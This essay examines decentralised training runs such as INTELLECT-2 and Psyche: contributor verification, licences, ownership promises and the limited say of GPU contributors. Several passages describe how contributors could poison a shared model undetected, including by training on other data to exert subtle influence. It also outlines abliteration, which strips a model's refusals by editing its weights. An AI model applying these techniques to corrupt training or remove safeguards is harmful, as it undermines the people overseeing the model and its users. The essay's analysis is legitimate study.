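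A large enough penalty makes this work as a deterrent. Suppose an honest file earns a reward of 1 and costs 0.8 to produce, and a fake costs nothing. A contributor who fakes saves 0.8 each time, but one time in ten loses the reward and incurs the penalty. The expected loss is 0.1 × (1 + penalty), so the penalty must exceed 7 for honest work to earn more than faking.

This reasoning assumes that cheaters want money. Someone who wants to change the model might accept the penalty. If validators inspect one file in ten, an average of nine bad files would get through before they caught one. Nine files would probably have little effect on a run with hundreds of contributing machines, but the risk is greater if many people do this together.

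### Why contributors could not pick their problems

INTELLECT-2 used this formula for the seed:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

If a machine had the address 7,000 (real addresses are much longer) and had uploaded two files in step 40, its seed would be 280,002. After another upload the seed would be 280,003, which would give a new draw of problems. Validators knew the address, the step and the number of uploads, so they could repeat the draw and confirm that the machine had worked on the right problems.

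Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this rule because contributors who chose their own problems might pick easy ones or ones they had already completed. An easy problem usually needs a shorter answer, which takes less compute, and resubmitting old work takes none. Easy problems also contribute little to training because the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves.

Preventing contributors from saving effort is a good reason to stop them from picking individual problems, but the rule also blocked choices made for other reasons. An owner who thought the run neglected geometry couldn't assign a machine to it, and an owner who objected to a problem couldn't skip it. This hardly affected INTELLECT-2's values, because all the problems were mathematics and programming. It would matter much more in a run that included tasks such as medical advice or political arguments, where a preference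 among tasks is partly a preference about how the model should behave.

Contributors' hardware influenced the work they got. Jaghouar and colleagues write in the launch post that they assigned short thinking budgets to machines with less memory and computing power, and longer ones to more powerful machines, so that all of them would finish at about the same time. Four RTX 3090 graphics cards were enough to take part, but someone who bought better GPUs would have generated longer answers. Prime Intellect still set the range of lengths.

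### INTELLECT-1 relied on trust

INTELLECT-1's contributors did more sensitive work than INTELLECT-2's, with fewer checks. The INTELLECT-1 machines calculated changes to the weights, whereas INTELLECT-2's contributors only supplied answers. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no way to prove that a node had trained on the right data or reported its result correctly. The heartbeat signals showed only that a node was still running.

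Prime Intellect relied on a small group of contributors and a private network. TOPLOC couldn't have checked the contributors' training work even if it had been ready, because it verifies how a model generates text.

Each node had equal weight in the average, so a single node accounted for a quarter of it when the run had 4 nodes and about 7% when it had 14. An owner who had secretly trained on other data could have shifted the shared model a little at every exchange. There is no sign that anyone did this. It would have been harder if Prime Intellect's staff operated the machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues don't say whether staff or owners did. Still, this was probably the run discussed here in which an individual GPU owner had the greatest technical ability to alter a model, though nobody had given the owners permission to do so.

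### Psyche's witnesses and the check that is missing

Psyche's contributors also calculate weight updates, so Nous Research faces the same problem as INTELLECT-1 in a network it wants to open to everyone. The coordinator contract's random seed determines each machine's data, so owners can't choose it. Because all machines use the same seed, they can tell what each of the others was supposed to do.

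The witnesses confirm that the other machines have shared their results. To keep their reports small, they record the results in a Bloom filter, which they send to the contract. The filter is a row of slots that all start at 0. When a result arrives, several formulas convert it into slot numbers, for example 2, 5 and 9, and the witness sets those slots to 1. Anyone can later check those slots to see whether the result arrived. It didn't if any of them is still 0, and it almost certainly did if all are 1, although other results might have filled the same slots.

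Nous Research describes witnesses as checking both that machines are active and that their work is correct, but a Bloom filter can only show that a result was among those received. A machine that trained on the wrong text and delivered its result on time would pass. To catch it, another machine would have to repeat the calculation and compare the results. This was the state of the system when Nous opened the test network in May 2025:

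| Part of Psyche | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of suppliers | Keep unknown machines out | Running |
| Random seed | Assign data and select witnesses | Running |
| Health checks | Remove machines that go silent | Running |
| Witnesses' Bloom filters | Record which results arrived | Running |
| Recomputing another machine's work | Detect wrong results | Planned, with a "theoretical model" only |
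| Limits on acceptable differences | Separate rounding errors from tampering | Being tested |

LambdaClass also writes that selected machines "should" recompute others' work and that ways to compare the results are still "being explored". Nous has worked on the code since then and may have added recomputation.

Comparing results is hard because machines that do the work correctly can still produce different results. GPUs round differently, and on Psyche each machine's copy of the model differs very slightly from the others, which affects which components it sends. Nous is therefore combining several measures of similarity. The Jaccard index, for example, divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. If one machine sends components 3, 8, 12 and 20 and another sends 3, 8, 12 and 31, the index is 3/5, or 0.6. The index ignores the order and size of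 the components, so Nous adds a measure of the total difference in values and a count of the positions where the two results differ.

If the limits are too strict, the network will punish honest machines, but Nous warns that limits that are too loose could let attackers have a "subtle and consistent influence" on the model. Rounding errors point in random directions and largely cancel out, while an attacker's changes could all point the same way. Over 10,000 steps, random errors of equal size typically add up to about 100 times a single error, while equally small changes in one direction add up to 10,000 times. Nous says it still needs experiments to find out how far an attacker could push a run this way.

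Until recomputation works, approving suppliers is the main protection against wrong results. Psyche's permissioned start is therefore a sensible precaution, though it excludes the home users Nous hopes to attract.

### Checking a choice instead of forbidding it

Contributors who may choose data can shift a model openly. If a group of owners added more Portuguese text, everyone could see it and argue about it. But the same freedom would help someone corrupt the model, because data that looks harmless can teach a habit that appears only later or in unusual situations. Reading the data isn't always enough to find the problem, as the experiment with owls and lists of numbers showed.

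Fixed assignment removes this risk, but it also removes contributors' freedom to choose prompts. TOPLOC could still verify work on prompts that contributors chose, because it only checks that the machine used a known model on a known prompt. A contributor could declare that prompt instead of Prime Intellect assigning it.

Gensyn's *Verde* makes the same separation possible for training. Gensyn, which builds software for machine learning on other people's machines, uses Verde to settle disputes between the machine that did a training job and one that checked it. Verde finds the first step, and the first operation within it, on which they disagree, and a referee recalculates only that operation. The referee needs to know what the job was but not who chose it.

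A small change to INTELLECT-2's seed rule could have let contributors choose the subject of their problems but not the individual problems. Contributors would have declared a category, such as geometry, before a step began, and the ledger would have recorded it. The seed would then have drawn problems from that category, and validators would have repeated the draw as before. If geometry normally made up 20% of the problems and contributors with 30% of the computing power had declared it, its share would have risen to 44% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2).

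Contributors might still have chosen whichever category was easiest, so Prime Intellect would have had to adjust the rewards or limit each category's share. Jaghouar and colleagues don't discuss such a design. Leaving it out was reasonable because it would have added work for little benefit in a two-week experiment on mathematics and programming.

If Psyche let contributors choose and declare their own training data, it would need a way to recompute their work, which it now lacks. Without that check, a contributor could declare one dataset and train on another, and the witnesses would still record that the result had arrived. With recomputation, another machine could repeat the work on the declared data and expose the difference. Better verification would therefore make it safer for Nous to give contributors a choice.

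Checking that contributors trained on the datasets they declared wouldn't show whether those datasets were good choices. A contributor could declare a dataset full of abuse, train on it, and pass every check. Someone would have to decide which datasets to allow, and a company that wrote the list alone would keep much of its current control.

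## Licences, publication and ownership of the trained models

When a run ends, the coordinating organisation decides whether to publish the weights, what to publish with them, and which licence to use. Prime Intellect and Nous Research have published weights from all of these runs.

| Model | Weights published | Licence | Also published | Upstream model and its licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 29 November 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Shuffled pretraining data, training code, Arcee's fine-tuning datasets | None |
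| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 285,000 RL tasks, training code | QwQ-32B, Apache 2.0 |
| Consilience | Checkpoints, May to August 2025 | None shown on the Psyche Foundation's list | Psyche's code | None |
| Data mix trial models | 2025 | None shown on the Psyche Foundation's list | Their shared starting weights | None |
| INTELLECT-3 | November 2025 | MIT | RL environments, training code | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, MIT |
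| Hermes 4.3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | The centrally trained version, evaluation answers and scores | Seed-OSS-36B-Base, Apache 2.0 |

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, originally written for software, let anyone copy, change and sell the material for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also lets them use any patents the publisher holds on the work. Someone who supplied GPUs to INTELLECT-1 for all 42 days therefore has the same rights in the model as anyone who downloads it.

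Neither company describes asking contributors about the licence or the release. Nous Research had planned an annealed version of Consilience, but none of the 13 models on the Psyche Foundation's page has a name that suggests it. The last update to a Consilience checkpoint is dated 14 August, so training probably stopped around then. The page doesn't list the models' licences, and publishing a file doesn't by itself give others permission to reuse it, so anyone who wants to build on a model should check its terms first.

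Nous Research published all of Hermes 4.3's evaluation answers and scores, and released the centrally trained version "as a research artifact". Anyone can therefore compare the two versions' refusals, which Nous didn't do in its post. The post doesn't offer the 5 million training examples, so outsiders couldn't trace any difference they found to particular data.

### Limits from upstream licences and from the training method

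The upstream licences for INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 placed few restrictions on the companies. Prime Intellect could legally have kept its improved version of QwQ-32B secret and sold access to it.

Meta's Llama models come with more conditions. *Hermes 4 Models by Nous Research*, an entry in LLM Reference's model catalogue, lists the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 models under the Llama 3 Community licence. This licence allows commercial use, but Meta's terms require, for example, that a company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users get separate permission. Nous could use Apache 2.0 for Hermes 4.3 because it switched to ByteDance's base model, though it didn't give the licence as a reason for the switch.

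Llama's licence may also have applied to INTELLECT-1's chat version. Since version 3.1, the licence has required anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it to begin the model's name with "Llama". Arcee AI used outputs of Llama-3.1-405B to train the chat version, which Prime Intellect published as INTELLECT-1-Instruct. The companies may have had Meta's permission or read the clause differently.

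The training method also made it difficult to keep the models private, because contributors' machines held complete copies of the weights in the pooled runs. On Psyche, Nous Research even lets new machines copy the weights directly from machines already in the run. A company that wanted to keep such a model to itself would have had to rely on contributors not to leak it, so open release was the natural choice. Prime Intellect also published INTELLECT-3, although that model had no such constraint.

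### Prime Intellect's promise of ownership

*Community-Owned AI Model Platform*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes Prime Intellect's protocol as letting people provide compute, data or code "in exchange for ownership stakes in resulting AI models". The profile presents this as how the system works now, but qualifies its discussion of the consequences with "if this works".

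The claim dates from the company's launch in April 2024, when Prime Intellect (2024) wrote that anyone would be able to contribute compute, capital and code to open models and "share in their ownership and benefits". It invited readers to sign up and "earn ownership in groundbreaking models". A protocol for collective ownership was the last of four planned steps, and only the first, a GPU marketplace, was running. The post ends with a disclaimer that it is not an offer to sell securities and that its views may change.

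Fortune (2024) kept the future tense when it reported the plan a day later. Prime Intellect was less careful in its press release about the same funding round, which described its platform as "empowering you to co-own AI models". The company was therefore the first to present the plan as fact, and Sacra's wording is close to that of the press release.

There is no sign that contributors to INTELLECT-1 or INTELLECT-2 received a stake in either model. Prime Intellect credited contributors on INTELLECT-1's model card, but neither that card nor INTELLECT-2's mentions shares, tokens or income. INTELLECT-2 had a ledger that recorded how much work each machine had done. A company would need such a record to divide up ownership, but there seems to be no rule for converting the recorded work into a stake.

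A token might provide that rule. According to defi-kai, a personal blog, Prime Intellect's token represents both governance and a claim on shared ownership of models, but the protocol is still a testnet on the Base blockchain. A testnet is a trial version, and its tokens normally can't be sold. Crypto projects sometimes reward early participants afterwards, so INTELLECT-2's contributors could still receive something, but it would be a gift from the company unless it had promised the reward beforehand.

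It is also unclear what a stake in a free model would be worth. Prime Intellect's launch post proposed "programmable licenses" as a source of funding, which presumably meant that users would pay and the protocol would divide the money. Releasing a model under Apache 2.0 gives up that income. If a hosting company earned $1 million from serving INTELLECT-1, it would owe the contributors nothing, whatever their stake. Prime Intellect could still share its own earnings from selling access to INTELLECT models, which it offers alongside others.

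*Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, from Pluralis, a company with a competing approach, sets out the opposite design. Pluralis wants to give contributors partial ownership in proportion to their training work, enforced by the technology instead of contracts. Many people could train a network together, but nobody could extract the full set of weights, so people would have to use the model through the protocol, which could charge them.

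Pluralis argues that without such ownership contributors have no incentive beyond the usual motives for open source, which it says have failed to produce foundation models. INTELLECT-1 is a partial counterexample, because 30 contributors helped to train it without any documented stake. But Pluralis points out that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, and INTELLECT-1 never had more than 112. Pluralis may be right that volunteers won't make up that difference. Its design has a serious drawback, however, since outsiders couldn't download the model, inspect its weights or retrain it, and even contributors who owned part of it could run it only through the protocol.

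Prime Intellect now talks about ownership mainly to customers. On its home page in 2026, the company invites businesses to "Own Your Intelligence" by training custom models on its platform, and tells them that they decide what trains and what deploys. This gives customers real control, but they have to pay for it.

Investors hold equity in Prime Intellect itself. The company raised $5.5 million in April 2024 from a group led by the crypto investors Distributed Global and CoinFund, and $15 million in February 2025 in a round led by Founders Fund. The $130 million round of July 2026, described in SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), brought in the investment arms of three hardware companies and took the total to over $150 million. By then the company claimed over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualised revenue.

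Clem Delangue of Hugging Face and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis both invested personally in Prime Intellect's first funding round. Their companies later lent GPUs for INTELLECT-1, but their stakes in Prime Intellect come from the investments, not the loans.

### Nous Research's token

Nous Research promised to pay GPU owners but has said much less about ownership. When it announced Psyche's test network, it wrote of "cryptographic incentive mechanisms" to motivate them but did not say what they would receive. Co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz (2025), for *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, that he wanted people to contribute idle machines "less as a donation but more as a transaction". At the time, Nous had not decided whether to pay them in its own token or in Solana's existing currency.

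The choice between payment in Solana's currency and payment in a new token matters for control. Someone paid in Solana's currency has sold a service and has no claim on the trained model. A new token could give its holders a vote on future runs or a share of income, but only if Nous wrote those rights into it. Otherwise, they could only sell it.

The same interview accompanied news of a $50 million investment, almost entirely from the crypto investor Paradigm. The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project* says the reported $1 billion valuation was for a token that didn't exist yet. If the whole $50 million had gone into tokens at that valuation, it would have bought about 5% of them, but neither report gives the terms or says how many tokens GPU owners would get.

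Schwartz also reports that Nous meant to spend much of the money on computing power. Nous may therefore be renting some of the GPUs on Psyche, and their owners would expect only a rental fee.

OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution* found no official announcement of a token but considered one highly likely. It noted that Venice, an AI service with its own cryptocurrency, had set aside an allocation for "the launch of Psyche's token" in that currency's documents. Someone at Venice evidently expected a Psyche token, but that doesn't commit Nous to issuing one.

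In July 2026, The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) reported that Nous planned to use the money to expand the products and business model of the Hermes agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Nous eventually raised $90 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, bringing its total funding to $158 million, according to *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026) from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3. Robot Ventures led the round, and Nvidia and Samsung took part. The article mentions neither a token nor rewards for GPU owners. Nous could still launch a token, but its business now seems to depend much less on attracting strangers' GPUs than it did in 2025.

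### Who gets the credit

Prime Intellect lists 29 names under the heading "Model Contributors" on the page for a higher-precision copy of INTELLECT-1. On the main model card, 28 of these names appear under "Compute Contributors". The missing name is "samsja", apparently the username of Sami Jaghouar, the technical report's first author. The higher-precision page has an empty placeholder where the main card has the full citation, so it is probably the older draft, and somebody seems to have corrected the heading.

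"Compute Contributors" is the better description, because "Model Contributors" suggests that the people listed helped decide what the model would be like, and for most of them there is no evidence that they did. The model card gives the number of independent contributors as 30, which neither list quite matches, particularly since both include Prime Intellect itself.

The technical report lists 12 authors, who worked for Prime Intellect, Arcee AI and other organisations. GPU suppliers received less credit for later runs. The INTELLECT-2 card acknowledges no one by name and refers to resources "contributed by the community", and Nous names none of the suppliers for Hermes 4.3.

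### Whether open weights make control harmless

Supporters of open release respond to worries about who decides by arguing that a coordinating organisation's choices bind nobody if anyone may download and retrain the weights. Once Nous Research has published a model, no single entity controls what happens to the copies, so its promise on this point is fair, though limited.

The argument is strongest for refusals, which are easy to change. Nous Research's post-training doubled the share of RefusalBench requests that Llama 3.1 405B answered. People can also remove refusals without retraining, using a method called abliteration. They give a model a few hundred harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern of internal activity that separates the two, and edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Many people do this, so Nous claims the top RefusalBench score only among "non-abliterated"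 models.

The ease of modifying open weights can also work against a contributor. A GPU owner who wanted a cautious model and got one couldn't stop others from removing the caution a week later. Open weights let people control their own copies, but many disagreements about values are about what other people's copies will do.

Changing what a model learned in pretraining is far more expensive. INTELLECT-1's data and code are public, so a critic could repeat the run with more mathematics or less FineWeb-Edu. The run used at most 112 GPUs for 42 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $225,000 at $2 an hour. Finishing Consilience's planned 20 trillion tokens from its last checkpoint would take about 70 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and cost around $16 million at the same price. A well-funded company could afford this, but very few of the people who lent machines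 under usernames could.

Even running the larger models takes powerful hardware. INTELLECT-3's 106 billion parameters take up about 212 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than one Nvidia H200 data-centre GPU can hold. Prime Intellect's model card therefore gives instructions for using two H200s, or one for a compressed version. Training the model further takes much more memory than running it, and whoever does so also has to prepare data and test whether the change has damaged the model's other abilities.

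Most users therefore probably take what the publisher gives them. Hugging Face shows how often people download a model in a month, and how many other published models claim to derive from it. A fine-tuned version has had further training. A quantised copy stores the weights less precisely so that it fits on cheaper machines, and behaves nearly the same. These counts come from different months of 2025 and 2026:

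| Model | Downloads in a month | Fine-tuned versions | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 176 | 1 | 3 |
| INTELLECT-2 | 25 | No figure | No figure |
| INTELLECT-3 | 17,748 | 3 | 18 |
| Consilience, latest checkpoint | About 170,000 | No figure | No figure |

People who republished INTELLECT-3 were six times as likely to make it easier to run as to change it. The only fine-tuned version counted for INTELLECT-1 may well be Prime Intellect's own chat model, and the three counted for INTELLECT-3 may include INTELLECT-3.1, which would leave very few by outsiders. The counts miss models that companies adapt privately and those whose makers didn't declare which model they started from, so the real number is higher.

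Consilience's 170,000 downloads are poor evidence that people were using the model. Psyche machines can fetch a checkpoint from Hugging Face when they join a run, so automated downloads may account for much of the total. Only 25 people had marked the checkpoint as a favourite, compared with 204 for INTELLECT-2, which had 25 downloads in the month counted.

Many people also never handle the weights. They use INTELLECT models through Prime Intellect's paid service, or Hermes through Nous's chat website, and the company decides which version they get. Hermes users can still change much of the model's behaviour by writing instructions, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. They can do this because Nous chose to train the model to follow instructions closely.

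Low reuse doesn't prove that open licences are useless. INTELLECT-1 was weak for its size when it came out, and by 2026 there were many better models under equally permissive terms. Someone who disliked INTELLECT-1's values would do better to start from a newer Qwen model, much as Prime Intellect did when it built INTELLECT-2 on QwQ-32B instead of on its own earlier work.

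## How much say contributors of GPUs have

The people who supplied GPUs to these runs had almost no say over the models. They could start and stop their machines, which affected a run's speed and once forced INTELLECT-1 to revert to a saved copy of the weights. But neither company describes a case where supplying GPUs gave someone influence over the data, the tasks or the hyperparameters. A few contributors helped make those decisions, but as experts or employees.

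### Who the contributors were

Jaghouar and colleagues count 30 compute contributors to INTELLECT-1 and thank 26 of them by name. At least five of those named are companies or projects: Arcee AI, Hugging Face, SemiAnalysis, the GPU rental firm Hyperbolic, and Autonolas, a crypto project that builds AI agents. Most of the rest are usernames such as @oldmankotaro and klee, and some names, such as NWO, could be a person or an organisation. The launch post also named Akash and Schelling AI as compute partners, but neither is among the 26, so they may have dropped out or appeared under other names.

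All the contributors provided servers with H100s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs. An eight-H100 server cost more than $200,000 in 2024, so few individuals would have owned one. Prime Intellect invited people to contribute through its platform, which rents out GPUs, and said that using their own hardware would become easier later. Many of the individuals therefore probably rented servers, in effect donating money.

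INTELLECT-2's technical report thanks 18 contributors. Two of the handles, @samsja19 and @jackminong, almost certainly belong to Sami Jaghouar and Jack Min Ong, who co-wrote the report. The handles resemble their names, and "samsja" also appears in what is probably a draft of INTELLECT-1's contributor list. A third handle, primeprimeint1234, resembles Prime Intellect's name and may belong to a member of staff. Jaghouar and Ong had a say over INTELLECT-2, but they would have had it without lending any GPUs.

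Eight of the 18 names also appear in the INTELLECT-1 report. One run was pretraining on English web pages and the other was reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so people who supplied GPUs to both probably cared more about showing that training over the internet works than about any particular data or training method.

The author list of the INTELLECT-1 report suggests that Prime Intellect invited outside authors for their expertise rather than their GPUs, though five people are a small sample. Seven of the 12 authors worked for Prime Intellect, three for Arcee AI, one for Hugging Face and one for Together AI, a cloud company. Together AI isn't among the contributors thanked for GPUs, while Hyperbolic, SemiAnalysis and Autonolas supplied GPUs but had no staff among the authors. Arcee's staff worked on post-training and Hugging Face's Elie Bakouch on the data, subjects they knew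 well.

Nous Research doesn't name the suppliers of Psyche's GPUs. The best clue is a reply on its forum, in *Doing a new 5090 build*, a thread started by the owner of a new home computer. Someone writing as "we", presumably a Nous employee, said the test network was taking on groups with 64 H100s for now and would accommodate smaller contributions over time. Renting 64 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $3,000 a day, and 64 is more than half of the 112 GPUs that INTELLECT-1 had at its peak, so Psyche's suppliers were probably companies.

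### What contributors could do to influence a run

| Channel | Did it exist? | Did contributors use it? | Did it change a decision about a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | No | – | – |
| Consultation | Neither company describes any | – | – |
| Submitting tasks or RL environments | Yes, at both companies | Yes, though it takes programming skill, not GPUs | Possibly some of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning examples |
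| Forum and chat | Yes | Very little on Nous's public forum | No known case |
| Withholding GPUs | Yes | Machines left, but nobody recorded why | One return to an earlier copy, with no change of recipe |
| Starting a run of one's own | Only by copying the public code | No known case | – |

Prime Intellect could have used its ledger as a list of voters. According to *Grouping for Smaller GPUs in SYNTHETIC-2*, a help page for the company's separate data-generation project, a contributor's total rises each time their machine submits data, and more powerful hardware usually earns more. The page also addresses whether these totals will lead to future rewards. Many contributors probably thought of their totals mainly as a possible claim to payment, which may be one reason there is no sign of anyone demanding a vote.

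Prime Intellect ran a live public dashboard for INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research has one for Psyche, but the dashboards show decisions the companies have already made. When Nous moved on from Consilience, it began the new phase on the day of the announcement, so people contributing GPUs had no time to comment before the change.

Contributing tasks was the most promising way to influence training. In the INTELLECT-2 report, Jaghouar and colleagues invite everyone to contribute RL environments as part of a plan for later runs, and describe this as work for people with specialised knowledge. But INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning used only Prime Intellect's own environments, so outsiders' environments can have influenced that model only through its synthetic fine-tuning examples, if at all.

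Nous Research has similar software for RL environments, called Atropos, to which outsiders can contribute. A thread on its forum advertises a $2,500 bounty for an Atropos integration. The bounty pays for a job that Nous has already specified, so the work is useful but gives the contributor no influence over what Nous trains. In its announcements, neither company credits an outsider's environment with changing how a released model behaves.

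Even if these channels worked well, they would give influence to programmers rather than GPU owners. Someone with a laptop and a good idea for a geometry environment could affect a model more than someone who lent eight H100s for six weeks. That may be a better way to distribute influence, but it gives none to GPU owners who can't program.

Nous Research's forum is the obvious public place for a contributor to object to a plan. In late May 2026 its index listed 19 topics and a total of 23 replies, posted over more than a year. The two topics about the direction of training had no replies, despite 249 and 141 views. "Nous Reserch Hub" and "Mining Pool Contributions" had the most replies, with six each. The five posts in the home user's thread are about hardware and how to get in, and nobody there asks what data the model will be trained on.

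In February 2026 Nous Research added a forum category for "Updates and Discussions on Training Runs". According to Nous Research's *Psyche Network Training Runs*, the category held two topics in March, one of which was its own description, and neither had a reply. Nous Research's *Community Guidelines* say that readers can influence the future of Psyche and the company by taking part in discussions. This is close to the default text of Discourse, a common forum program, with the names filled in, so it is weak evidence that Nous planned to let forum members decide anything.

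Both projects also have chat servers, where members probably talk far more than on the forum. A contributor may have persuaded an employee there to use a particular dataset, which would leave little public trace. Both companies also publish their code, so anyone can propose changes to it. Their reports don't credit chat or code proposals with changing a training recipe, but a public record of rejected proposals would be stronger evidence that contributors have little say.

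Finally, a contributor could start a separate run. The roadmap in Prime Intellect's launch post for INTELLECT-1 ends with a platform that lets anyone start a training run on distributed GPUs. Nous Research hoped that many researchers would test ideas in parallel and that Psyche would scale up the promising ones, but it doesn't say who would decide which were promising. There is no documented case of a contributor starting a large run on either network. The code is free to copy, but the contributor would have to find the other GPUs.

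### Doing most of the work without bargaining power

In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated rollouts did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted cluster that changed the weights. Their share of the total was therefore

4.5 / (4.5 + 1) = 82%

Jaghouar and colleagues also give a rounder ratio of four to one, or 80%. Both figures are upper limits on the share of the work outsiders did, because some of the rollout machines apparently belonged to the authors and the calculation leaves out the validators' work.

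The contributors' bargaining power depends on how much worse off Prime Intellect would be if they left, not on the fact that they do four fifths of the work. In INTELLECT-2's main run, enough verified answers for a batch were ready about 29 minutes after the new weights went out, and the cluster trained on a batch in about 21 minutes. The contributors were slightly slower than the cluster, so losing machines would have delayed the run.

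If 800 equally fast machines had been working at once, losing one would have lengthened the 29 minutes by about two seconds, and losing half would have lengthened it to at most 58 minutes. These figures are rough, because Epoch AI's count of more than 800 nodes may be a total for the whole run and real machines differ a great deal in speed. They still show why objectors could be ignored individually but not if hundreds acted together.

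Hundreds of contributors would have found it hard to act together. Only the orchestrator could see the machines' internet addresses. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting contributors' machines pass the weights to one another but decided against it, partly because machines that could see one another's addresses would have been easier to attack. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left contributors with no way to contact each other through the system. They would have had to organise elsewhere, such as on X, where many of them seem to have accounts.

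Prime Intellect also decided how much outside work the run needed. Shorter answers would have reduced it, as in the trial run, where a batch was ready after 22 minutes. Filtering increased it, because the run kept requesting answers until a batch had enough useful ones. Jaghouar and colleagues call this convenient because it allowed them to use more outside machines. The 82% was therefore partly a result of a recipe that suited many contributors. A company that disliked its contributors' demands could have chosen a recipe that needed fewer contributors.

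The low price of replacing contributors' GPUs also limits their say. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting one eight-GPU server for all 42 days of INTELLECT-1 would have cost about $16,000. If a contributor had threatened to withdraw a server unless Prime Intellect added more mathematics pages, the company could have replaced it for at most that much. Replacing every contributor's GPUs would have cost no more than about $225,000, roughly 4% of the $5.5 million that Prime Intellect had raised that April. The company would have lost its demonstration of a pooled run, which was the point of the project, but it could have finished the model. A year later it trained INTELLECT-3, a much larger model, without any GPU contributors.

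Large suppliers on Psyche may have had a stronger bargaining position. Hermes 4.3 trained on 24 nodes, and a group with 64 H100s could have supplied a third of them. Such a supplier could ask for concessions before signing up, and a private agreement might never become public. It would most likely ask for a better price, since a company renting out GPUs has little reason to care about a customer's data mix.

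Contributors would have more bargaining power if training companies came to depend on GPUs they couldn't rent elsewhere. The INTELLECT-1 report suggests something like this could happen, with pooled networks one day exceeding the capacity of any centralised facility. Until then, an organisation that can afford to rent a cluster can train a model without giving contributors a say.

### Leaving and complaining

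*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can exit, as customers do when they switch brands, or use their voice by staying and complaining, as members of a political party often do. GPU contributors to Prime Intellect and Psyche runs could easily leave but had hardly any say in them.

GPU suppliers could leave Psyche especially easily. Nous divided training into epochs partly so that they could leave on short notice when they found more profitable work, and it expected this to make training cheaper by attracting GPUs that would otherwise be idle.

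Exit can change an organisation's behaviour only if the departures hurt it and its managers understand the reason. Psyche reduces the harm by having other machines redo the missing work, and a supplier who leaves in protest looks the same as one who found a better price. To protest by leaving, a GPU owner would also have to explain why, which is a form of voice.

Hirschman started from Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly although customers could switch to trucks. Managers didn't worry much about losing customers because public money covered the shortfall, and the customers most likely to complain left first. Similarly, Prime Intellect and Nous had investors' money to fall back on, and the contributors with the strongest opinions about data may have left early or never joined. This might explain some of the silence on Nous's forum, but hardly anyone posted there about anything,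 so I wouldn't put much weight on that explanation.

Contributors who leave a training run can't take their past work with them. Someone who disliked INTELLECT-1's late change of data mix could have withheld their GPUs from the last fifth of training, but their earlier contributions would have stayed in the weights. They could have protested effectively only if they had known about the change beforehand. The launch post mentioned a late switch of data but didn't say which kinds of text would get a smaller share.

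### Whether computing power should confer a say

The companies' own descriptions could reasonably lead a reader to think that joining a run means helping to make decisions about it. The INTELLECT-1 report says that large models can come from a "community-driven approach". Nous Research lists models that no single entity controls as one of Psyche's benefits, under the heading "Alignment".

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work describes the many people who already contribute to AI systems, for example by labelling images, without gaining any influence over them. Sloane and colleagues warn that organisations can use the word "participation" to make an ordinary system look democratic. Supplying GPUs to INTELLECT-2 was participation as work in their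 sense, although most GPU contributors are much better off than image labellers and joined by choice.

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, ranked eight forms of public involvement by how much power they give people. Informing people is the third rung from the bottom and consulting them is the fourth, while the top three give them a real share of the decisions. A public dashboard belongs on the third rung, so by this measure the contributors had less influence than residents at a badly run planning meeting, where officials at least have to hear their views.

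There is a good case, however, for letting the companies decide. They published their plans before asking for help. Contributors could read that INTELLECT-1 would be a 10-billion-parameter model trained largely on FineWeb-Edu, and anyone who objected could keep their GPUs out of it. Donors to a cancer laboratory don't expect to choose its experiments. The researchers also knew far more than most contributors about which data mixes work, and a weak model would have benefited nobody.

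GPU owners may also be the wrong people to set a model's values. Several usernames on the INTELLECT lists refer to cryptocurrency trading, such as @toptickcrypto and @mev_pete ("MEV" is the profit traders make by controlling the order of transactions). A group of crypto traders doesn't represent the people who will use the model or be affected by it. If votes were proportional to GPUs, the owner of 64 H100s would have 64 times the influence of someone with one, and most people would have none. A company that decides alone can consider the interests of users who own no GPUs, though it may not.

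The INTELLECT-1 report presents Bitcoin as a precedent for pooling computing power, because its network grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years. The owners of that hardware, known as miners, have some influence, since each chooses which software to run and no company owns the network. But many Bitcoin users didn't accept that miners alone should decide on changes. In 2016 and 2017, an upgrade called SegWit needed signals of support in 95% of newly mined blocks, and it stalled for months. Some users then threatened to reject blocks from miners who didn't support it, and miners soon adopted it.

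But these arguments are stronger reasons to deny GPU owners control of a run than to deny them any choice at all. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, lets people say which disease they would like their computers to work on. Scientists still design the simulations, and the research doesn't seem to suffer from giving donors this limited choice.

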